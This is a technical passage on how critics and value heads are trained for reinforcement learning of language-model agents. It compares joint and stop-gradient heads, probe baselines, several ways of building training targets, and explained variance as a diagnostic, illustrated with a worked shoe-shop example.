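The policy loss here is filtered imitation, in which the agent learns to reproduce a recorded token only if the token's estimated advantage exceeds a threshold. If the filter worked on whole clicks in the shoe shop, with a threshold of zero, the agent would imitate recorded clicks on A (advantage +0.30) and ignore recorded clicks on B (−0.20). The method tolerates a poor critic because even with a random filter, the agent would still imitate a random part of the data.

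In any arrangement, a poor critic can harm the agent by producing wrong advantages. Joint training can also harm the agent when the advantages are right, because the value gradient changes the weights that the agent uses to write its actions. Suppose the policy loss would move a shared weight by +0.02 and the value loss would move it by −0.05. With a value-loss coefficient of $\lambda=1$, the weight moves by −0.03, which is the wrong direction for the policy. With $\lambda=0.1$, it moves by +0.015, which keeps most of the policy update but makes the value estimate slightly worse.

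The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If a new value head predicts 0.1 and the attempt earns a reward of 1, the slope of the squared error is 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8. If success gives a reward of 10, as in VETTA's environments, the slope is −19.8, so the gradient from the value loss to the backbone is eleven times as large. Grigsby and colleagues multiply the reward by 100 in BabyAI, a grid-world game with text instructions. They set $\lambda$ to 8 there and to 1 in their other environments, and normalise the values with a method called PopArt so that $\lambda$ needs less tuning.

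Training the backbone through LoRA also limits how many parameters the losses share. On the smallest agent, MoonDream2, LoRA has only 1.6 million trainable parameters, while the final layer of the Q head has about 105 million for the card games tested, so the value loss has many parameters that it doesn't share. Discarding the LoRA matrices also restores the original model.

The results show that joint training can work. In BabyAI, the agent's success rate rose to nearly 100%. In a test on 27 simple browser tasks, MoonDream2 learned from a fixed, very noisy set of recorded actions. Success on the "click-tab" task was 16.7% with plain imitation and 66.5% with the filter, though success on "click-tab-2-easy" stayed at zero with both. None of these experiments includes a separate critic or a stop-gradient version, so they don't show whether sharing the backbone helped or hurt.

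Gaven, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *SAC-GLAM*, made part of that comparison. Their agent was Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters, playing a text game in which it picks up objects and grows plants and animals. They adapted soft actor-critic, a method that learns from stored experience, and put a Q head with two hidden layers on the agent's last decoder block. They then varied two things:

- The value gradient either continued into the layers shared with the agent or stopped at the head.
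- The head either read the state alone and produced one Q-value for each available action, or read the state followed by one action and produced a single Q-value.

Letting the value gradient through to the agent worked better than stopping it, and state-action input worked better than state-only input. Gaven and colleagues had worried that the gradient might impair the agent's pretrained abilities, but in this test the benefit of a faster-learning critic outweighed that risk. They suggest that state-action input was more stable because the hidden state already contains information about the action. State-action input requires one pass through the model per action, so a page with 50 links needs 50 passes, while the state-only head needs one.

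I would treat this only as a reason to try joint training. The comparison used a simplified game with three objects and didn't include a separate critic, and the paper reports the results as learning curves averaged over two seeds.

### Stopping the value gradient at the head

A stop-gradient head reads the agent's hidden states during training, but the value loss treats them as fixed inputs, so its gradients cannot damage the backbone. Policy training continues to change the backbone, so the head must keep adapting to new features. The head is also limited to the information that pretraining and the policy loss have put in those features.

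FACTOR, the method in *How Much, Then Where*, uses this arrangement for multi-turn agents. Its two-layer head learns from the outcomes of short extra rollouts started partway through a task. After 50 training steps, the paper compares the head with outcomes on held-out trajectories:

| Environment | Correlation between predicted and observed returns | Correct sign of a step's credit |
|---|---|---|
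| ALFWorld | 0.91 | 88.4% |
| WebShop | 0.87 | 85.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.83 | 82.7% |

The last column shows how often the sign of a step's credit matches the sign of an independent estimate from 16 rollouts. In ALFWorld, agreement rose from 79.2% in the first ten training steps to 92.1% in training steps 40 to 50, so the head kept up with the changing agent over that period. A high correlation alone would be less convincing, because a head can achieve one by separating easy tasks from hard ones.

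These figures suggest that a 7-billion-parameter agent's hidden states contain much of what a V head needs, even when the value loss doesn't influence them. However, the paper has no run in which the value gradient reaches the backbone, so it is unknown whether stopping the gradient helps or hurts. The added memory is small, but the extra rollouts raise the number of environment interactions to 3.5 times that of the method FACTOR builds on, and training time to 1.25 times.

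### POISE: a linear probe on the agent

Choi and colleagues go further and use a linear probe, a regression from hidden states to a single number. Their method, POISE, trains models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as maths and coding. The probe takes two averages of hidden states from one layer in the middle of the network, one over the last few prompt tokens and one over the last few reasoning tokens, along with three measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs and about as many parameters.

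The probe predicts the expected reward for the prompt. This prediction serves as a baseline, the number that training subtracts from the actual reward to get an advantage. POISE makes two attempts at each prompt, and each attempt takes its baseline from the other one:

$$A^{(1)}=R^{(1)}-g(\phi^{(2)}),\qquad A^{(2)}=R^{(2)}-g(\phi^{(1)})$$

Here $R$ is an attempt's reward, $\phi$ the features read from it, and $g$ the probe.

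The swap is necessary because a baseline must not depend on the response it is judging. The shoe shop shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that the probe reads the hidden states after the click and has learned to recognise which product the agent chose. It then predicts 0.75 after a click on A and 0.25 after a click on B. Those are exactly the average rewards that follow, so subtracting them leaves nothing to learn from:

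| Where the baseline comes from | Average advantage of A | Average advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| The true value of the results page, 0.45 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| The same attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Another attempt | +0.30 | −0.20 |

In the last row, the other attempt clicks A or B in the agent's usual proportions, so its prediction averages 0.45 whichever product the agent clicked in the first attempt. Single baselines are noisier than the true value, but they aren't biased towards either click.

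Choi and colleagues train the probe to predict the reward of the other attempt at the same prompt, so it never learns directly from the outcome of the response it reads. The baseline is still somewhat biased, because a response that looks sound also suggests an easy prompt. The probe therefore predicts a higher baseline for good responses than for bad ones to the same prompt, and good responses get too little credit.

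The effect in training was large. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Version of POISE | Attempts per prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 25.8% |
| All features, baseline from the same attempt | 1 | 40.7% |
| Prompt features only | 1 | 47.5% |
| All features, baseline from the other attempt | 2 | 50.1% |

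The version that used a baseline from the same attempt lost 9.4 points, even though it could cover twice as many prompts with the same number of attempts. The prompt-only version needs no swap because the model computes the prompt's hidden states before it writes anything.

Training could also use the second attempt as a baseline without a probe, by subtracting its reward. In a larger experiment on six types of task, POISE beat this simpler method by 1.7 points on Qwen3-4B and by 1.6 points on OLMo-3-7B, averaged over 17 benchmarks. That difference is the best estimate of what the probe contributes.

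The linear probe's correlation with measured success rates varied only from 0.807 to 0.834 across layers 1 to 35 of Qwen3-4B. But the uncertainty measures alone reached 0.780 in a related test, so they may have hidden differences between the layers. Replacing the linear probe with a deeper network did not improve the correlation. Choi and colleagues refit the probe at every training step on recent attempts, and its accuracy stayed stable as the model changed.

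### Carrying POISE over to multi-turn tasks

The POISE experiments, including those on a tool-calling dataset, use one response per prompt, and Choi and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work. Applying POISE directly to multi-turn agents would give each trajectory one baseline for its starting state. Every turn would then receive the same advantage, which is the weakness of GRPO that a critic is meant to fix.

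A baseline for each turn is harder to take from another attempt, because attempts soon reach different pages. If one attempt clicks A and the other clicks B, their next pages might have values of 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. Using 0.25 as the baseline for A's page would not bias the training, but that baseline would be 0.50 too low and would remove little noise.

A multi-turn agent can avoid borrowing by reading V at the last prompt token of each turn, before it chooses an action. FACTOR does this, so its results are more relevant to agents. However, V read at this point can't use the information in the response. In one of POISE's ablations, hidden states from the reasoning alone gave a correlation of 0.821, while those from the prompt alone gave 0.569. The gap may be smaller for agents, because the prompt at a later turn contains the agent's earlier responses and their results, whereas the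 prompt for a maths problem contains only the question.

One could also sample a second response to the same page and read the baseline from it. The software would never execute this response, so the method would need extra text generation but no extra environment. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

### A frozen backbone with a trained head

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, keep the agent and the critic apart but freeze the critic's backbone. Their agent operates an Android phone by tapping and typing, and learns from about a thousand recorded trajectories per set of tasks. The critic is LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Training has three stages:

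1. LLaVA learns to answer yes or no to whether an action will noticeably change the screen. The labels come free from comparing successive screenshots.
2. Bai and colleagues freeze LLaVA and train a Q head on its hidden state at the yes-or-no token, along with a V head that helps to stabilise training.
3. The agent, a separate model, learns to imitate the action with the highest Q-value out of 16 candidates, provided that its advantage is positive.

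The value loss trains only about 1% of the critic's parameters. The Q head also receives features from two smaller encoders, BLIP-2 for images and BERT for text. Bai and colleagues mention freezing BERT only for a compute comparison, which suggests that they otherwise trained BERT along with the head.

The first stage addresses a failure that Bai and colleagues found in LLaVA, which can describe a screen well but often cannot predict what a click will do. If the hidden state barely reflects the action, a Q head on top of it can only learn the value of the screen. In the shoe shop, it would predict 0.45 for both products. Appending the action to the input, as in SAC-GLAM, is therefore not enough when the backbone is frozen.

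The ablation on web-shopping tasks supports this explanation:

| Features for the Q head | Success rate of the resulting agent |
|---|---|
| None (the agent that collected the data) | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 as released | 31.9% ± 1.3 |
| BLIP-2 and BERT only | 47.6% ± 5.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after learning to predict screen changes | 58.0% ± 2.1 |

The 26-point gain over LLaVA as released is far larger than the variation between runs. It is also the clearest result in these papers on how to prepare a backbone for a Q head.

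Bai and colleagues also compared Digi-Q with training a whole critic on the value loss, using a model with 3 billion parameters. They measured how often the sign of the advantage agreed with human judgements of 483 states. The fully trained critic was less accurate for the same compute, and past a certain point more training made it worse. By their estimate, each training sample takes 68.4 trillion operations for the full critic and 1.1 trillion for the head alone. Digi-Q could therefore train on 460,000 samples, including repeats, with about two-thirds of the compute that the full critic used for 15,000.

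That comparison favours Digi-Q because the full critic did not get the first stage of training and, according to Bai and colleagues, was hard to tune. The comparison shows that naive end-to-end training can fail, but not that freezing a well-prepared backbone is better than fine-tuning it.

The memory needed depends on whether the data is fixed. With recorded trajectories, a builder can run the frozen model once over each state and action, save the hidden states, and unload the model before training the head. If the agent keeps collecting new data, the frozen model has to stay available. The first stage needs enough memory to fine-tune the backbone, but the agent doesn't have to be in memory at the same time.

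A frozen critic can also go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes, because its features suit the situations in the original data. Bai and colleagues expect that online training would need a critic that stays reliable through those changes. The screen-change task may not transfer to every environment. It would suit ALFWorld, where a failed command returns a message that nothing happened. On a command line, successful commands often print nothing, so labels based on visible changes would train the critic to overlook useful actions.

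### A separate critic

PPO conventionally gives the critic its own copy of the agent's weights and trains all of them on the value loss, so the policy and value losses can't interfere with each other and the critic can develop whatever features it needs. The critic can also be smaller than the agent or come from a different model family, as in ArCHer. Besides the extra memory it needs, the main weakness of a separate critic is that a very large model has to learn values from sparse final rewards while the agent it evaluates keeps changing.

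Choi and colleagues compared their probe with separately trained critics on 20 combinations of model and dataset, using models of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. Both estimators trained on 4,096 examples and then predicted success rates on new prompts. The probe had the lower average error in 16 of the 20 cases and the higher correlation in 18.

This comparison is not decisive, because the critic read only the prompt, whereas the probe also read a finished attempt. On one maths dataset with Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.870 for the probe and 0.676 for the critic. In the ablation on the same model, a probe that read only the prompt had a correlation of 0.569, below the critic's, although the two tests may not have used identical data. A few thousand examples are also very few for training a critic with billions of parameters. On a coding dataset, the Qwen3-4B critic had a correlation of 0.056,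 so it had learned almost nothing.

The comparison in actual training is fairer, because PPO's critic predicts a value at every token and so can read the response as the model writes it:

| Average score | PPO with a separate critic | POISE |
|---|---|---|
| Seven maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| 17 mixed benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| 17 mixed benchmarks, OLMo-3-7B | 49.3 | 49.9 |

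POISE leads PPO by less than a point in each comparison, and in the larger comparisons the lead depends on a single domain. With Qwen3-4B, the lead comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, and PPO is about 0.2 points ahead on the other 15. With OLMo-3-7B, the lead comes entirely from two science benchmarks. The results are best read as a tie, which is still good for POISE because its probe has a few thousand parameters and PPO's critic has billions.

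The tie may not hold for multi-turn agents, because Choi and colleagues ran PPO with GAE's $\lambda$ at 1, the setting that depends least on the critic's accuracy. Turn-level methods often set $\lambda$ below 1, which makes them more sensitive to the critic's errors, so a separate critic may help them more.

On current evidence, a builder who needs only V, on an agent with several billion parameters, should start with a stop-gradient head. It adds only megabytes, it cannot damage the agent's weights, and FACTOR has shown that it can work over many turns. If its predictions are poor, the builder can next try letting the value gradient into the backbone with a small weight, which takes fewer resources than training a separate critic. With a Q head, the builder should first check whether it gives different scores to good and bad actions on the same page. If the scores barely differ, the hidden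 states probably lack information about the action, and Digi-Q's results suggest fine-tuning the backbone before making the head larger.

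## Turning final outcomes into training targets

Whichever backbone a value head reads from, it learns from examples that pair a step with a target number. The environment supplies only the final reward, so the builder needs a rule for working out the targets of all the earlier steps. Different rules give different numbers for the same attempts. In the shoe shop, take four attempts that clicked A, three of which succeeded, and four that clicked B, one of which succeeded. Without discounting, three common rules give these targets:

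| Rule | Click on A | Click on B | Question the target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.75 | 0.25 | How often does the present agent succeed after this click? |
| Expectile of 0.7, an average that leans towards the better outcomes | 0.88 | 0.44 | How well would a somewhat better agent do after this click? |
| Best child in a tree of attempts | 1 | 1 | Can an agent succeed after this click if it always makes the best recorded choice? |

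Temporal-difference learning with GAE aims at the same number as the average outcome, but uses the estimator's own predictions to reduce noise.

### Averaging outcomes

The simplest method copies the final outcome onto every step. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) trains part of its critic this way, to predict at every point in an attempt whether the attempt will succeed. Individual labels can mislead, since the click on B gets a label of 1 in every lucky success, but the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are both lowest when the prediction equals the average label. For example, a head trained on the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0 after clicks on A minimizes its loss by predicting 0.75. Averaging several outcomes before training leads to the same prediction, with less noise in each label.

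The builder can get several outcomes for one step in two ways. One is to save the state after the click, restore it several times and let the agent finish from there each time. The other is to run the whole task many times and group the attempts that share the same history and action. Both give Monte Carlo estimates, which are averages over random samples.

The standard error of such an average is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true success rate and $n$ is the number of outcomes. For A, four continuations leave a standard error of 0.22 on the estimate of 0.75. Sixteen would reduce it to 0.11, and 75 would reduce it to 0.05. Four are often enough to rank these two clicks because the gap between them is large. If the builder repeated the exercise many times, A would come out ahead about 89% of the time and behind about 3% of the time, and the rest would be ties. Most pairs of actions are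 much closer than that. The head can smooth out some of the noise by learning from many similar pages, but this requires more pages.

Fresh continuations are also slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters takes 3 to 6 seconds per step. Four continuations from every step of a ten-step attempt add about 180 steps, or 9 to 18 minutes if they run one after another. *ProAct* avoids this by using a random policy instead of the agent to finish the task. This is faster, but the average then measures how often random actions succeed. In the shoe shop, random clicks would almost never end in the right purchase, so A and B would both score close to zero.

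### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury's AgentPRM, from February 2025, groups whole attempts and so never has to restore a state. It repeats three stages:

1. The current agent attempts each task several times. The software files every attempt under each state and action it contains. The target for a state and action is the average discounted reward of the attempts filed there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
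2. The PRM learns to predict these targets by cross-entropy, with the target as a "soft" label. For a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.75.
3. The agent learns to prefer responses with higher PRM scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the agent of the previous round.

The penalty matters because the targets reflect the previous agent's performance. After the agent changes, the loop returns to the first stage and collects new attempts.

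Choudhury used Llama-3.2-3B for both the agent and the PRM, and tested them on the 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

| Success rate | Agent alone | Agent with the PRM choosing from 16 responses per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The last round added only three tasks for the agent alone. It is unclear how many attempts these gains required, since the paper gives the budget as 10,000 attempts per round in one place and attributes the same results to 70,000 in another.

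Grouping attempts by state helps only when several attempts reach the same state. All attempts at a task start in the same state, but their histories soon diverge, and Choudhury notes that few states are visited more than once. For most later steps, the "average" is therefore the outcome of a single attempt. The early steps get the most reliable labels, although they are furthest from the reward.

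For small budgets, Choudhury also tried mixing in the advantage $A^{\mu}$ of an existing reference agent:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

With 10,000 attempts and no mixing, success fell from 64% to 32% during training before recovering. With mixing at $\alpha=0.5$, it rose steadily to 82%, compared with the reference agent's 65%. However, the mixed version used much more data, because the reference agent's values came from another 70,000 attempts.

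### Passing the best child's value up a tree

QLASS, by Lin and colleagues, builds a tree for each task. The root is the task description, each node below it is a step, and different continuations from the same step form separate branches. The method produces targets as follows:

1. A fine-tuned agent samples complete attempts, which become branches. An expert demonstration of the task becomes another branch.
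2. The agent returns to early nodes and samples further continuations. It may branch only near the start, to a depth of 3 in WebShop, 6 in ScienceWorld and 8 in ALFWorld.
3. If an attempt ends with a reward of zero, the software stops expanding the nodes on its branch. This pruning saves the budget for more promising branches.
4. Starting from the ends of the branches, each node takes its own reward plus 0.9 times the highest value among its children.
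5. The software rescales the values within each tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

The fourth step is the update rule of Q-learning, a classic method for finding the best possible policy:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

The maximum runs over the actions that the tree contains.

Without the discount, both clicks in the shoe shop get 1, because at least one attempt succeeded after each. With the discount of 0.9, the target depends on how quickly the best attempt succeeded, but still not on the success rate. If the agent chooses a colour and buys after either click, both get 0.9² = 0.81. If the success through B took one extra click, B gets 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The three failures after B don't affect its target in either case.

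This target suits a better future agent. For an agent that always found the right route from B's page, the correct value of clicking B would be 1. The present agent fails from that page three times in four, so a label of 1 is far too high for it. Lin and colleagues' agent falls somewhere in between. Their estimator guides its later choices, so it should do better than the agent that built the tree. But the estimator chooses between only two sampled actions per turn, and it cannot pick an action that the agent never proposes.

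Taking the maximum outcome across attempts sets targets too high when the environment is random. If product A is in stock during one attempt and sold out during another, the maximum reflects only the attempt where it was in stock.

Pruning also affects the labels in all-or-nothing tasks. If the first continuation after a click fails, the click gets no more continuations and keeps a label of 0 unless another attempt happens to repeat it. The first continuation would fail for A in one tree out of four and for B in three out of four. Across many similar trees, the average labels would move back towards 0.75 and 0.25, so the estimator would learn something closer to the present agent's success rate than the formula suggests. WebShop is less affected because a partly correct purchase earns more than zero.

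The rescaling can also give the same action very different labels in different trees. Suppose that every attempt in a tree succeeds by searching, clicking, choosing a colour and buying:

| Node | Value before rescaling | After rescaling, all attempts succeed | After rescaling, one attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Search | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Click on product | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
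| Choose colour | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Buy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One failure anywhere in the tree sets the minimum to 0 and leaves the other values unchanged. The same search therefore gets a lower label on a task the agent never fails. Rescaling preserves the order of actions within a tree, so it does little harm when the estimator only compares candidates on one page. A builder who wants to read the scores as probabilities or compare them across tasks should skip rescaling.

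Lin and colleagues compared three targets on the same trees: the best-child value, the average of the final rewards, and the outcome copied back to each step. For each target, they trained an estimator, used it to guide the agent as it generated new attempts, and fine-tuned the base agent on those attempts together with the expert demonstrations. The best-child target produced the best agent, and the average did slightly better than the copied outcome. This test favors targets that help find good attempts to imitate, which is the purpose of a best-case value. It does not show which target most accurately predicts the present agent's success.

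### Implicit Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning is risky when a builder has only a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot grow a tree of new ones. Its update takes a maximum over all possible actions, and the estimator may greatly overrate some that are absent from the records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, which approximates the maximum without scoring any unrecorded action. The token-level method ILQL is based on IQL.

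IQL changes the squared error so that predicting too low costs more than predicting too high:

$$L_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2$$

Here $u$ is the target minus the prediction, and $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.7$, the squared error has a weight of 0.7 when the prediction is too low and 0.3 when it is too high. The expectile is the prediction with the lowest expected loss.

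Suppose that the records contain four next choices on A's page, three leading to a reward of 1 and one to a reward of 0. The best prediction $m$ balances the two kinds of error:

$$0.7\times 3\times(1-m)=0.3\times 1\times m\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=0.875$$

On B's page, with one success and three failures, the same calculation gives 0.7 / 1.6, or about 0.44. The expectile is the ordinary average at $\tau=0.5$ and approaches the value of the best recorded choice as $\tau$ approaches 1. At $\tau=0.9$ the values are 0.96 for A and 0.75 for B, so the gap between the clicks shrinks as the imagined agent improves.

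IQL applies the expectile to the agent's choices but not to luck in the environment, which requires two separate updates:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\big]$$

V learns the expectile over recorded actions, and Q learns the ordinary average over the situations that follow an action. In the deterministic shop, the Q-value of the click on A is the value of A's page, 0.88. In the earlier variant, where A is out of stock one time in six and its page is worth 0.90 otherwise, the second loss still gives the click its correct Q-value of 0.75. A single expectile update on the same targets would give 0.83, which is too high because it gives extra weight to the cases where A is in stock.

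The optimism compounds over turns. Suppose the agent succeeds from B's page only if it makes two good choices in a row, each with probability 0.5. The average outcome is 0.25, but the expectile is 0.7 at the second choice and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 at the first. A value of $\tau$ that seems cautious for WebShop may therefore be too optimistic for ALFWorld, where episodes are longer.

This optimism lets IQL combine good parts of different attempts. Kostrikov and colleagues show this in a small maze with one optimal recording and 99 recordings of random movement. When the estimator learned the value of average behaviour, the values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. With $\tau=0.95$, the values stayed close to optimal. On six harder mazes, which a simulated four-legged robot has to navigate, IQL scored 63 on average, compared with 21 for a method that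 used the value of average behaviour. On nine robot locomotion tasks, where the recordings included many near-optimal attempts, the two methods scored almost the same, at 77 and 76. An expectile above 0.5 is therefore most useful when complete good attempts are rare.

This kind of combination is harder for language agents because their state is the full history, so two attempts that reach the same web page by different routes are formally in different states. Most recorded states have only one recorded action, so the expectile can't favor better actions over worse ones there. IQL helps only if the network assigns similar values to similar histories. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the critic a step-level input instead of the full interaction history, which should make matching states more common. It applies IQL to complete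 utterances, reading Q at the last token.

### Temporal differences with GAE

Temporal-difference learning trains a prediction towards a later prediction in the same attempt. The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues, from November 2025, combines it with GAE in a loop:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task.
2. The PRM predicts a Q-value $M_t$ for every action in a batch of attempts.
3. GAE mixes these predictions with the final outcome to produce targets.
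4. The PRM learns from the targets, and the next batch uses its updated predictions.

With $\gamma=1$ and steps numbered from 0 to $T$, the targets follow a simple recursion:

$$\hat Q_T=\text{outcome},\qquad \hat Q_t=(1-\lambda)M_t+\lambda\,\hat Q_{t+1}$$

(Taken literally, the published formula for the last step adds the outcome to the PRM's prediction of that same outcome, which would count the reward twice. The recursion avoids this.)

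Xi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so an outcome $n$ steps away has a weight of $0.95^n$ in the target. On short tasks, this keeps the method close to copying the outcome. Their WebShop episodes last at most six steps, so the outcome makes up at least 77% of even the first action's target. In BabyAI, where episodes can last 20 steps, that share can fall to 38%.

The loss has two parts. The "promise" part is the squared error between the prediction and its target. The "progress" part compares the change in prediction from one step to the next with the change in target:

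$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

Xi and colleagues intend this second part to teach the PRM the advantage of each step. But the recursion implies that the change in target is only $1-\lambda$ times the GAE advantage. At $\lambda=0.95$, a step with an estimated advantage of +0.30 gets a progress target of 0.015. In practice, this part mostly pulls neighbouring predictions together. Performance fell when they removed it, so it seems to help, though perhaps by smoothing noisy predictions.

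They compared their targets with Monte Carlo labels. In the table, best-of-8 means that the agent makes 8 complete attempts and the PRM picks one by the score of its last step. In 8×8 beam search, the PRM keeps 8 partial attempts and scores 8 possible next actions for each:

| | WebShop success, Monte Carlo | WebShop success, temporal difference | BabyAI reward, Monte Carlo | BabyAI reward, temporal difference |
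|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| Best-of-64 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Beam search, 8×8 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Relative number of tokens sampled for training | 1.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

The saving in tokens is clear. The best-of-N gains on WebShop are 1 to 2 points on a test set of 100 tasks, which is too small to show that the targets are better. The 5.5-point gain in beam search is more substantial.

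The Monte Carlo baseline was also weak. It labelled a step 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeded, instead of averaging their outcomes. In the shoe shop, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 16 continuations after B succeeded, so A and B would almost always get the same label. Averaging the same continuations would have required no extra sampling. The baseline also took its steps from one attempt per task, while the temporal-difference method learned from 16. The comparison therefore doesn't show that temporal differences beat a proper average.

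### Choosing lambda for the targets

Researchers disagree about how much a target should rely on the estimator's own predictions. *Le Critique* (2026) always uses $\lambda=1$, which makes the target the observed outcome, and advises against lower values in training language models because they bias the agent's updates. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses reference settings of $\lambda=0.80$ between turns and $\lambda=0.95$ within a turn. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that $\lambda=0.7$ worked better in software engineering tasks than either observed outcomes alone or one-step temporal differences.

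Part of the disagreement arises because the critics are used differently. The critic of Zainullina and colleagues only selects actions and attempts at test time, so a bias that lowers all candidates' scores equally doesn't change its choices. A critic that supplies advantages during training can pass its bias on to the agent. With a low $\lambda$, targets early in a task also depend most on the critic's predictions, and Liu and colleagues found that ordinary PPO critics ranked actions little better than chance when the end was far away. A sensible first run uses $\lambda=1$, which doesn't require accurate initial predictions. The builder can then lower $\lambda$ and check whether rankings on held-out attempts improve.

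### What each method demands of the environment

| Method | What the environment must allow | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fresh continuations | Returning to any intermediate state | The agent's own attempts |
| Choudhury's grouped attempts | Restarting the task, with repeatable responses to the same actions | Many attempts per task |
| QLASS | Returning to early intermediate states | The agent's own attempts and an expert demonstration for each task |
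| Implicit Q-learning | Nothing during critic training | Recorded attempts with varied actions, including failures |
| Temporal differences with GAE | Restarting the task | Several attempts per task |

All five methods need a final outcome, but expert demonstrations can replace it when there is none. Choudhury's InversePRM learns to tell expert steps from the agent's own, using the difference $Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')$ as its score. With 10,000 demonstrations, it raised ALFWorld success from 64.9% to 82.8% in one round and to 86.6% in two. The expert that supplied the demonstrations reached 91.0%.

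Returning to an intermediate state is easy in WebShop, where replaying the same clicks leads to the same page, but much harder on a real computer. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment "non-serializable" if software cannot save its state partway through and restore it later. Their example is a Docker container, an isolated system in which a coding agent runs commands. A checkpointing tool exists, but it cannot reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes.

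Replaying commands in a fresh container is slow, since the commands may include compiling a program or running its tests. Running four continuations from each step of a 50-step attempt would require replaying 4,900 commands, in addition to running the new ones. The replay may also reach a different state, because timing, random numbers and outside services can change the results.

The builder can still start a new container and run the whole task again. Zainullina and colleagues collected 80,000 attempts at 6,500 software issues this way, gave each attempt a final reward of 1 or 0, and trained their critics on those records. Copied outcomes and temporal differences both work with such data because neither needs a second continuation from the middle of an attempt.

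Some actions allow no second attempt. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples, and concludes that repeated rollouts are not feasible for such agents. The paper proposes a score that needs no step labels and is computed from a model's token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. A builder who wants a value head can train it on existing logs, with copied outcomes or implicit Q-learning, or collect attempts in a simulated copy of the environment. Logs usually contain only one action per situation. If each customer's order was run only once in the shoe shop, no record would show both A and B from the same results page, and the head would have to infer the difference from similar pages.

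## Training the estimator without destabilising it

A new head's first predictions are close to random, so the advantages the agent learns from are too. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a phone over many turns, reports that the policy collapsed immediately when the critic started from random weights. Several remedies exist, but much of the evidence for them comes from single-turn mathematics, where the model writes one long answer without interacting with an environment.

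### Explained variance

The usual measure of a critic during training is explained variance:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the observed return and $V$ the prediction. If an agent earns rewards of 0 or 1 and succeeds half the time, its returns have a variance of 0.25, so errors with a variance of 0.20 give an explained variance of 0.2. A critic that always predicts the same number scores 0, and there is no lower limit. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of −39 in one setting with a 27-billion-parameter terminal agent, meaning the errors had forty times the variance of the returns. With the return variance of 0.25 from the example, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the critic would be predicting values far outside the possible range.

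Even a perfect critic rarely reaches an explained variance of 1, because it cannot predict luck. In the shoe shop, the true values after the first click are 0.75 and 0.25, and a critic that predicts these values exactly has an explained variance of only 0.24. On the results page, where every attempt has the same value of 0.45, the best possible score is 0. A critic can also get a high score by separating easy tasks from hard ones, even if it cannot tell good steps from bad ones.

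Explained variance is only meaningful if $R$ is the observed outcome. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, first measured it against a bootstrapped target on single-turn mathematics. The score rose quickly to nearly 1 because the target contained the critic's own earlier predictions, but training remained unstable. Yang and colleagues also recommend computing both variances over the whole batch, since averaging separate scores from each GPU gives a biased result. Explained variance also ignores a constant error. A critic that is always 0.3 too high gets the same score as a correct one, so logs should also include the average error.

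Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why zero is a natural warning line. They split the variance into three parts:

$$\text{EV}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{state}}-\sigma^2_{\text{critic}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{state}}+\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}$$

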